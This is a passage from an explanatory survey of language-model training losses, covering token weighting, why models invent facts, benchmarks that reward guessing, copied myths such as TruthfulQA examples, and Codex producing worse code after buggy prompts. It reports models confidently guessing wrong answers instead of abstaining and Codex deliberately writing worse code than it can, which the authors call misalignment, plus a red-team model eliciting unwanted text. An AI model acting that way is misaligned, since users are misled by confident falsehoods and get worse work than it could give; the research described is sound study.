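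Li and colleagues tested the effect of improbable tokens by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on selected tokens from each solution. Training on only the most probable 10% of tokens worked best under all three losses they compared. Under log loss, the least probable 10% caused most of the damage.

### How much of the gain is sharpening?

Training on the most probable tokens can teach a model little new mathematics, since it already predicted them with near certainty. More likely, the training makes the model more consistently choose tokens it already rated as probable. Both groups of researchers sampled mathematics answers at temperature 1.0, which favors a model with more concentrated probabilities because it samples fewer improbable tokens over a long solution.

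Another of Wu and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B generate solutions, kept about 140,000 with correct final answers, and fine-tuned the model on them. Log loss gave an average of 24.0% and Dynamic Fine-Tuning gave 35.4%. Since the model was trained on its own correct solutions, wrong answers or an unfamiliar style can't easily explain the gap.

A fair test would compare the losses after tuning the temperature for each model. In the MixCE experiments on reverse KL, a clear advantage under plain sampling largely disappeared once the researchers tuned decoding.

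Sharpening can also reduce coverage. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on correct solutions written by Qwen3-4B. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was nearly the same with the plain-probability loss (39.6%) as with log loss (39.2%). But with the plain-probability loss, at least one of 16 sampled answers was correct for only 61.0% of problems, compared with 68.1% with log loss. On the same measure, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 62.5% with the plain-probability loss and 69.6% with log loss, compared with 62.8% before fine-tuning. The difference was small for the other two models, and one of them did slightly better with the plain-probability loss.

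### Medical questions and unfamiliar puzzles

The advantage of the plain-probability loss disappeared when Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 23,000 examples of medical reasoning. For each model, the plain-probability loss and log loss gave average scores within two points of each other across ten sets of medical questions. Log loss was slightly ahead for three of the four.

Log loss worked better than the plain-probability loss on puzzles in which models had to read words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. After training on 40,000 puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer 35.2% of the time with log loss and never with the plain-probability loss. On a measure that gives credit for near misses, training with log loss raised its score from 44.9 to 82.5, while training with the plain-probability loss lowered it to 10.2. The other three models solved at most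 1.3% of the puzzles even with log loss, so the contrast in exact answers rests mainly on one model.

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by how well each model could predict the demonstrations before fine-tuning. The average probability per token was 0.76 to 0.81 in mathematics, 0.50 to 0.59 in medicine, and 0.01 to 0.07 for the puzzles. The plain-probability loss multiplies each token's weight under log loss by the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.01 has a hundredth of the effect it has under log loss. A model that starts with such low probabilities can hardly begin to learn. Developers can measure the average probability before training and use it to choose a loss.

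Other tests broadly fit this account. Log loss did better in seven languages that the models knew poorly, including Wolof and Zulu. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 16.1% on questions in these languages after training with log loss and 11.5% with the plain-probability loss. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was already strong at programming, and it scored 77.8% on programming after training with the plain-probability loss and 74.7% with log loss.

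Li and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to follow general instructions. In direct comparisons adjusted for length, the plain-probability version won 41.0% of the time with 3 billion parameters, 49.6% with 7 billion and 57.5% with 14 billion. The larger models were also trained with much lower learning rates, so size was not the only difference.

Which loss works better depends on the quality of the demonstrations as well as the strength of the model. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B answered 82% of questions correctly on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. With correct training labels, log loss raised this to 95.0% and the plain-probability loss to 93.4%. When the researchers introduced errors into the labels, accuracy fell to 27.0% with log loss but was still 91.6% with the plain-probability loss. A loss that gives less weight to labels the model considers unlikely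 limits the damage from wrong labels when the model already answers most questions correctly.

The theoretical analysis by Li and colleagues has a similar condition. They prove that the loss that is better for strong models is worse for weak ones, but the proof covers only the start of training in a simplified setting, and it requires a suitable rate of wrong labels.

### Confidence and importance

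All these methods weight tokens by the model's confidence, which is different from their importance to the reader. In the earlier example of a summary that gives the time of a meeting, a model might be evenly split between "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", and also between "noon" and "midday". The plain-probability loss gives both choices a weight of 0.25, so it treats the serious error and the harmless one alike, just as log loss does.

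The result is worse if the important word is surprising. Suppose the meeting is usually on Monday and the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of only 0.02, while "noon" still has 0.5. Log loss gives "Tuesday" a weight of 0.98, about twice that of "noon". The plain-probability loss gives "Tuesday" a weight of 0.02, so the choice between "noon" and "midday" has about 13 times the influence on training. Discounting improbable tokens works in mathematics because those tokens are often matters of style, but in other texts they may contain the important information.

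Wu and colleagues found this problem when teaching a model facts. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, ordinary fine-tuning with log loss raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.1%. They recommend ordinary fine-tuning for teaching a model new facts.

Kang and Hashimoto's older method, loss truncation, drops whole examples with the highest loss and has the same weakness. In their headline-generation experiments, they dropped the 60% of examples with the highest loss. More than 80% of headlines with a log loss above 40 contained unsupported facts, but a correct and unusual headline would also have a high loss.

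The theoretical case for truncation is based on how easily a classifier could tell the model's output from human text. A model that gives zero probability to 5% of the references and otherwise matches them has infinite log loss, but even the best classifier gains only a small advantage. Kang and Hashimoto prove that log loss on the remaining data gives a useful limit on that advantage.

The high accuracy ratings for their headlines also depended on generating many candidates and choosing from the 10% with the lowest loss. This selection lowered the score on a diversity measure from 0.88, with loss truncation alone, to 0.12.

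A second model can help distinguish high-loss tokens that are useful to learn from those that are noise. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to pretraining in *Rho-1*. They trained a reference model on a small, carefully chosen collection of text. For every token in a larger collection, they then subtracted the reference model's log loss from that of the model in training, and trained only on the tokens with the largest difference. The other tokens remained in the text as context.

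Suppose the model in training gives probability 0.01 both to a digit in a random serial number and to the next token in a proof, so each has a loss of 4.6. If the reference model also gives the digit 0.01, the two models' losses are equal and training skips the digit. If the reference model gives the proof token 0.5, its loss is 0.7, which is 3.9 lower, and training keeps the token. The plain-probability loss would give both tokens little weight.

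Lin and colleagues continued pretraining two models on mathematical web pages. The 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1% on mathematics tests when trained on only the best 60% of tokens, compared with 21.6% when trained on all of them. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.2% when trained on the best 70%, compared with 55.8% when trained on all tokens.

Selecting tokens might save effort because, in their analysis of ordinary training, the loss fell notably for only 26% of tokens. It stayed low for another 51%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. A token's loss alone was not enough to identify the useful part of the data.

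However, the reference model brought in information from half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, some generated by GPT models, which the ordinary training run did not use. When Lin and colleagues selected tokens without such high-quality reference data, average results improved by up to 3.3%. The choice of reference data also determines which tokens count as useful, so a reference model trained on mathematics would be a poor guide to which details matter in a news report.

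### Long reasoning traces

Improbable tokens can matter in mathematics too. Since late 2024, many models have written long reasoning traces before they answer. In these traces they try an approach, find a problem with it and switch to another. Developers often fine-tune smaller models on such traces. Yu and colleagues compared log loss with the plain-probability loss on mathematics solutions of three lengths. The short solutions came from NuminaMath-CoT and averaged 426 tokens. Qwen3-4B wrote the medium solutions in its normal mode, averaging 1,337 tokens, and the long ones in its "thinking" mode, averaging 9,062. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five sets of mathematics problems.

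| Model | Short, log loss | Short, plain probability | Medium, log loss | Medium, plain probability | Long, log loss | Long, plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 48.4 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 33.9 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 46.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 | 21.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 23.3 |

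The plain-probability loss did clearly better on short solutions, but it did worse on long ones for every model. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to which tokens are hard to predict. In short solutions, these are often just unusual wording. Long solutions contain many words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which can mark the point where the writer abandons a mistaken approach. These turns are hard to predict, so the plain-probability loss gives them little weight in training.

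The length of the answers provides some support. After training on long traces, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 29,000 tokens per answer with the plain-probability loss and about 14,000 with log loss. The model trained with the plain-probability loss apparently had not learned when to stop. But the two Qwen3 models wrote shorter answers with that loss than with log loss, so a failure to stop cannot explain the whole result.

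The three sets of solutions differ in source as well as length. The short solutions came from a public collection, while the other two sets came from a language model and included only solutions with correct final answers. The advantage of the plain-probability loss almost disappeared on the medium solutions, which were still fairly short for reasoning traces. A better match between the demonstrations and the models being trained could account for part of that change. Yu and colleagues also used the same training settings for both losses, without tuning them separately, and tested no models above 14 billion parameters.

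Changing the data helped more than changing the loss. With log loss, moving from short to medium solutions raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 19.9% to 39.2%, whereas changing the loss on the short solutions raised it to 33.9%. Every model did best with log loss on long traces. The large gains that Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found may therefore depend on a type of demonstration that developers of reasoning models can now replace.

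### When any correct answer would do

Token weights reduce the penalty for departing from a demonstration, but the demonstration is still the target. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead aims for the model to produce any correct answer. A question may have millions of correct answers, and each demonstration shows one of them. The model does not need to reproduce how often people choose each answer.

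Maximum likelihood works in this setting if the demonstrator's behaviour belongs to a small set of known possibilities. With 1,000 possible demonstrators and 10,000 correct demonstrations, Joshi and colleagues' bound guarantees an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But describing exactly how a person chooses among correct answers can be much harder than describing what makes an answer correct. Joshi and colleagues therefore assume only that the rule for correctness belongs to a small set, and prove that maximum likelihood can then fail no matter how many demonstrations are available.

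In the simplest example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one rule only 0 is correct, and under the other both are. If the first rule is true, every demonstration shows 0, which fits both rules. A model that answers 0 to every question in the training data and 1 to every new question has the highest possible likelihood, yet it is wrong on all new questions. The theorem shows only that some model with maximum likelihood fails. A neural network trained only on answers of 0 would probably keep answering 0.

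Joshi and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can fail even when only one model maximizes the likelihood. The learner considers one model for each rule, and each model chooses evenly among the answers its rule accepts. Suppose the true rule accepts 11 answers (1 and 11 to 20), a false rule accepts 10 (1 to 10), and the demonstrator always gives answer 1. The false rule's model gives this answer a probability of 1/10, and the true rule's model gives it 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false rule, and the resulting model is correct only 10% of the time. More demonstrations of answer 1 strengthen the preference for the false rule. This failure depends on the restricted choice of models, because a more flexible model could learn to always give answer 1.

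Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that keeps a weight for each possible rule for judging answers. For each question, it adds up the weights of the rules that accept each answer and gives the answer with the highest total. It then receives a correct demonstration, but no feedback on its own answer. It removes every rule that rejects the demonstration, doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer, and leaves the other weights unchanged.

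This procedure makes at most log₂ N mistakes when there are N possible rules. The learner gives the answer with the most support, so doubling never adds more weight than is removed, and the total never rises above its starting value of N. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so after M mistakes that weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed N. With a million possible rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, even if every question has a vast number of correct answers.

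The result shows that a learner can match a demonstrator's accuracy without matching the distribution of the demonstrations. But the procedure is not a practical replacement for log loss, because it must store a weight for every possible rule and search for the answer with the most support. This is infeasible when each rule corresponds to a different setting of a large neural network's parameters.

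## False answers to factual questions: invented facts and copied myths

A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday the way it can work out the answer to a mathematics problem. If the date was not in its training text, it can only guess, and the user gets an invented fact. A model can also repeat a false claim it learned in training, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Both errors look to the user like confident false statements, and people often call both hallucinations.

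Invented facts and copied myths have nearly opposite causes. A model invents facts because it fits the training data imperfectly, and it can do so even if every training text is true. It repeats myths because it copies poor demonstrations in that data, so a better fit may make the myths more frequent.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It invented a different date in each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), although his birthday is in the autumn.

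### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that fits its training text well can be expected to invent some facts at a predictable rate. The result applies to arbitrary facts, which can't be predicted from a rule, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million correct statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. Deleting one statement at random would then have a 20% chance of removing that person's birthday from the text entirely. The share of statements whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of how often the next birthday statement will be about a person the text hasn't covered. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

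People will go on writing such statements, and log loss heavily penalises a model that gives them too little probability. About 20% of a well-fitted model's birthday statements will therefore also be about people whose birthdays were not in its training data. For each of these people, the model has no evidence favouring any of the 365 possible dates. Out of 1,000 birthday statements it generates, about 200 will be about such people, and on average fewer than one of those 200 will be right.

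Kalai and Vempala's bound holds with 99% probability and has this form:

rate of invention ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration measures one kind of mismatch between the model and real text. The bound is informative for lunches, where possible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths. It is uninformative for birthdays, because there are only 364 falsehoods for each truth, which makes the third term 300/364, or 0.82.

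The 2025 paper has a tighter version, which also covers models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". For birthdays it is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question has an answer only once in the data, N is the number of examples and δ is the miscalibration. With 100 million examples and s at 20%, the two middle terms come to 2 percentage points, so the model errs at least 18% of the time, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is close to s, so no proof could push the bound much higher.

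### From writing statements to judging them

The newer proof relies on comparing the generation of statements with the judging of them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, presents the proof again.

Take a set V of valid statements and a set E of plausible false ones. Half the items in a test come from real text, which contains only valid statements, and half are falsehoods picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test if it labels a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of falsehoods. The theorem is

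generation error ≥ 2 × test error − |V|/|E| − δ

If the model labels a falsehood valid, it must have given that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|. The test presents the falsehood with probability 1/(2|E|), so the falsehood adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the test error.

If the model labels a valid statement false, it gave that statement a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model puts the same total probability below the threshold as real text does. Valid statements below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest must be on false statements.

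When the test covers only people whose birthdays are missing from the training text, the model has no evidence and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Every statement's probability is then just below the threshold, so the model labels them all false and gets exactly half the test wrong. The theorem gives a generation error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

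The comparison also predicts where pretrained models should be reliable. They can learn spelling and grammar from patterns that recur constantly, and they rarely get country capitals wrong because the training text repeats them many times.

Some errors don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Models process text as tokens instead of letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got the right answer by spelling the word out first.

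Invented references are harder to explain. Most publications appear in several places, such as journal sites and authors' home pages, so the bound does not require a model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. A network has to store titles along with everything else it learns, and it stores them less reliably than a database does.

### Which assumptions matter

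Kalai and Vempala's result that language models must hallucinate depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. The theorem needs a weaker condition, that statements above the threshold have about the same total probability under the model as in real text.

Training with log loss tends to produce calibrated models. If a model placed 30% of its output above a given probability threshold but only 20% of real text lay there, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss. This account fits OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, in which the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam, and the match became worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on an exam differs from the kind in their proof.

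The bound does not constrain a model that replies "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact. In the birthday example, its miscalibration would be about 20%, which cancels the guarantee. Its log loss would also be worse, since it would give almost no probability to birthdays that people write. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

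Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not by itself make a model abstain when it has not learned the answer. A calibrated model learns how often writers admit ignorance, but those writers were often familiar with facts the model has not learned. The author of an obituary, for example, knew the date of birth and had no reason to abstain, even if the model has not learned that date.

In simulations, Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) found that the rate of invented facts rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once in training. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. In some cases this halved the rate of invention, but it also increased miscalibration and KL divergence from the data, the quantity that maximum likelihood minimises.

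Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied the probability a model puts on statements outside its training data. They proved, within Kalai and Vempala's framework, that any model that makes such new statements will, with high probability, make some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone cannot prevent this as long as the model keeps making new statements. A model can still avoid false statements by abstaining, because "I don't know" is not a new claim about the world.

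Both results also assume that a model cannot tell which unseen statements are more likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for a statement such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can check by a rule even if nobody has written it before. The theorems therefore do not show that a model must err when it draws new conclusions from facts it has learned.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) objects to a different set of proofs, which use computability theory to show that every model must fail on some inputs. It accepts that these failures exist but proves that, with good enough data and a suitable algorithm, their probability can be made as small as one likes. For arbitrary facts, who is right depends on whether the share of facts seen only once shrinks as training sets grow. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections,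 the fraction of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows.

### How tests reward guessing

Developers normally train a base model further before releasing it as an assistant, so the theory also needs to explain why models still invent facts after that training. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that might give any credit for expressing uncertainty.

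OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The paper reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined only 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. With one point added for each right answer and one deducted for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −51.

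Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%.

To test the idea, they gave four models the SimpleQA questions with and without a safeguard, in which the model wrote two independent answers and abstained if it judged that they disagreed. The first two columns of scores show ordinary accuracy when the question stated no scoring rule. The last two show scores when the question stated a rule equivalent to losing one point for an error.

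| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, with safeguard | Stated penalty, one answer | Stated penalty, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Developers would reject the safeguard for every model if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it for every model if they used the stated penalty. Stating the rule also changed the answers. GPT-5 without the safeguard scored 0.18 when the researchers mentioned the penalty, but would have scored 0.05 if they had applied it without mentioning it.

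The models still guessed too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment trained no models, so it shows what the new scoring would favour but not how much developers could gain by training for it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, outside tests, users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers.

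### TruthfulQA and copied myths

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA* to measure false answers that models learn from people. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, and some people would answer them wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, replied that you may develop arthritis.

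To make the questions hard, the team tried a first batch on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more similar questions without testing them. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of the questions in a sample of 250. The figure for the best model, GPT-3 with an instruction that encouraged truthfulness, was 58%.

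Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

The scoring explains part of this pattern, because it counted vague or irrelevant replies as truthful if they contained nothing false. The best model gave answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person. But vagueness cannot explain the whole pattern, because larger models also did worse when choosing between fixed true and false answers.

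Lin and colleagues used GPT-3 to filter the questions, so the selection might also have exploited some quirk of GPT-3 unrelated to imitation. To check this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. On the original questions, larger GPT-Neo/J models did worse, as larger GPT-3 models had, even though the GPT-Neo/J models were not used for filtering. Both findings support the explanation that larger models had learned human text more accurately, including its myths.

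Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning with an objective other than imitation would improve truthfulness more than increasing model size alone. Later results supported this. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF and DPO among the methods that have reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. The decline in truthfulness with size therefore applies to models from 2021, most of which had no such training.

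TruthfulQA is no longer prominent. Kalai and colleagues did not include it among the ten benchmarks they reviewed. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. Researchers still cite it for the distinction it drew. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses it to argue that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing.

### Remedies for each failure

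Remedies for invented facts often do little against copied myths. Asking a model the same question twice and comparing the answers catches a guessed birthday, because two guesses rarely match. But a model that has learned that broken mirrors bring bad luck will probably give that answer both times and pass the check. Rewarding "I don't know" has the same weakness, since a model can assign high probability to a myth that its training text supports.

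Among the ways to train a model to abstain, *I-CALM* (2026) mentions training on explicit abstentions and adjusting the reward to account for abstention. Training on examples of abstention is awkward because developers must first find out which questions the model cannot answer. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem if it scores the model's own answers and penalises errors more than abstentions, since the model then learns which of its guesses tend to be wrong. It can learn this because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model's internal activity contains signals about whether its answer is accurate.

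Retrieval lets a model look up documents before it answers, which supplies missing facts rather than teaching the model to admit that it doesn't know them. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, since the model or another program can check the answer against the text. A study by the marketing agency First Page Sage, described in Blake's *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (2026), found that combining web retrieval with extended reasoning reduced the hallucination rate to 8.6%.

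However, a model that has learned to guess will still guess if retrieval finds nothing useful. Retrieval can also bring in a myth from an unreliable page.

Developers can try to counter copied myths by removing false text from the training data, labelling it during pretraining, or using human preferences to make myths less probable. Preference training works only to the extent that raters recognise the myths, because a rater who believes a myth will not mark it down.

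### Hallucination rates in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, models still often invented facts when answering obscure questions from memory. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports that on SimpleQA, the August version of GPT-5 was right 46% of the time and hallucinated 49% of the time, while the October version was right 44% of the time and hallucinated 52% of the time. These figures have a small margin of error, since OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the dataset is faulty.

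AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, more directly measures the tendency to guess. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) reports June 2026 rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 were only four points apart on the firm's index of general ability, so ability alone does not determine how often a model guesses.

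By November the best result was far lower. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The model also narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 in the benchmark results described in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026), so it had not become cautious at the expense of ability. A rate this low is strong evidence that the bound for base models does not limit finished systems.

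Other tests still find frequent errors. Blake reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at a low reasoning setting, made factual errors in 16.7% of responses on the company's internal tests, down from 53.6%. Invented references also continue to cause harm. Voss reports that a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Lawyers' wider use of AI could account for much of that increase.

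Models also make mistakes on questions whose answers they have learned. In December 2026 Google DeepMind introduced Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time it is asked. The best model scored 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. The failures are unlikely to come from facts seen only once in training, because a model that had never learned an answer would not usually get it right.

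## Buggy code and weak chess games: learning from flawed demonstrations

Programmers publish a lot of faulty code, and a model trained on it will sometimes write worse code than it is able to. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed this with Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on Python code from GitHub. Codex solved fewer programming problems when the examples in its prompt had subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the difference was greater for larger models.

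### The Codex experiment

The team used 158 problems, each with a written description, a correct solution and automatic tests. For 30 of these problems, the team also wrote a solution with a subtle bug. One buggy program was supposed to list the planets between two given planets, but it worked only if the user named the planet nearer the sun first. It gave the right answer for Mercury and Uranus but an empty list for Earth and Mercury.

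Codex did best on the problems when it was first shown three correct examples, rather than three buggy ones or none. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still solved more problems than smaller ones after buggy examples. However, the gap between results after correct examples and results after buggy ones was wider for the larger models.

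Chen and colleagues call a model misaligned if it gives a worse answer than the user wants, even though it can give the better one and can tell which one the user wants. The results after correct examples show that Codex could write better code. To conclude that Codex can also tell which code the user wants, they assume that a little fine-tuning would be enough for it to recognise the instruction to write correct code.

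The buggy examples might also have been so unlike the training data that they disrupted the model's predictions in general. Chen and colleagues think this played little part, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose common kinds of bug, such as mistyped characters and off-by-one errors.

Log loss rewards a model for matching the quality of the code it continues. Suppose half the files in the training data come from careful programmers, who put bugs in 2% of their functions, and half from careless ones, who put bugs in 20%. With no earlier code to go by, the next function has an 11% chance of containing a bug. If a file opens with three correct functions, its author is more likely to be careful, and the chance falls to 8%. If it opens with three buggy functions, the author is almost certainly careless, and the chance rises to 20%. The model with the lowest log loss reproduces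 all three rates.

This may also explain the effect of size. A small model that cannot distinguish a subtle bug from correct code can do no better than to use the 11% rate in all three cases. A larger model that can distinguish them lowers its loss by adjusting to the context.

Models also reproduce specific bugs. Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, had models complete code where programmers had made a mistake and later fixed it. The models wrote correct and buggy code about equally often, and 44% of their bugs were identical to the original mistake. The training data may have included the faulty versions.

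One response is to repair the code before or after the model completes it. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested three such methods, including one that rewrites the finished program. All three did better than plain completion, though they worked less well on realistic bugs than on bugs made by changing a single operator. Chen and colleagues suggested changing the training instead, by removing buggy code from the data, using human feedback, or labeling code by quality so that users can ask the model for high-quality code.

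### Labelling text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared filtering, labelling and three other methods with plain maximum likelihood in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal details such as names and email addresses, and following Python's official style guide. For each task, an existing program scored every sentence of text or line of code in the training data. These scores served the same purpose as the reward model's scores in the Reddit experiment.

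| Method | Treatment of text with a low score |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes documents with a low average score and repeats the rest to make up the number of tokens |
| Conditional training | Keeps every sentence but puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of every token in a bad sentence |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies the log probability of a sentence by exp(R/β), where R is its score |
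| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same after subtracting the model's own estimate of the score from R |

Conditional training still uses maximum likelihood, but on text with "good" and "bad" markers added. When the model generates text, the software supplies the "good" marker and blocks the "bad" one. Suppose 30% of the training sentences are bad, and the scoring program mislabels one in twenty of them as good but makes no other errors. Then only 2.1% of the sentences marked "good" are bad, so a model that fitted the labelled data perfectly would write bad sentences at that rate, compared with 30% without labels. Filtering with the same scores could achieve the same rate, but the model would learn nothing from the discarded text.

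Text from the model trained by plain maximum likelihood had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. Conditional training lowered it to 0.0011. Filtering ranked first or second on every task and did better than conditional training on code style.

However, filtering usually reduced general ability more. Korbak and colleagues estimated ability by the KL divergence from GPT-3's output to each model's, and filtering scored worst of all the methods on this measure in the personal-details and code-style tasks. The measure is biased towards models trained in the same way as GPT-3, so they also ran ordinary tests. Conditional training was slightly better than plain maximum likelihood at predicting the last word of a passage, and came closest to matching it on a set of language-understanding tasks. It did worse than plain maximum likelihood on programming problems. Only filtering caught up there, when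 each model was given 100 attempts per problem.

Both weighting methods reduced unwanted text only slightly and also made the models considerably less capable. The formula may explain why they had so little effect. For toxicity, R ranged from 0 for a harmless sentence to −1 for one that was certainly toxic, and the team set β to 1 for reward-weighted regression. The most toxic sentences therefore had exp(−1), or 37%, of the weight of harmless ones, and training still made them more probable.

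Unlikelihood training lowered toxicity a lot but did little for the other two tasks. The model trained this way against toxicity also became poor at predicting the last word of a passage. The method penalises every token in a bad sentence, including harmless words that the model needs elsewhere.

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether developers could wait until after pretraining to add the labels. On personal details, models trained conditionally from the start scored 0.0013. Those that switched to conditional training for the last 1.6 billion tokens scored 0.0018, and those that switched for the last 0.3 billion scored 0.0023. Even 0.3 billion tokens was a tenth of all the training, a far larger share than developers normally use for fine-tuning.

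The same programs labelled the training data and scored the models' output, so a model could score well by avoiding only the kinds of bad text that those programs detect. The models also remained open to attack. A second language model searched for prompts that drew out unwanted text, and after ten rounds it was still finding more effective prompts for every method.

### Removing bad text or keeping it

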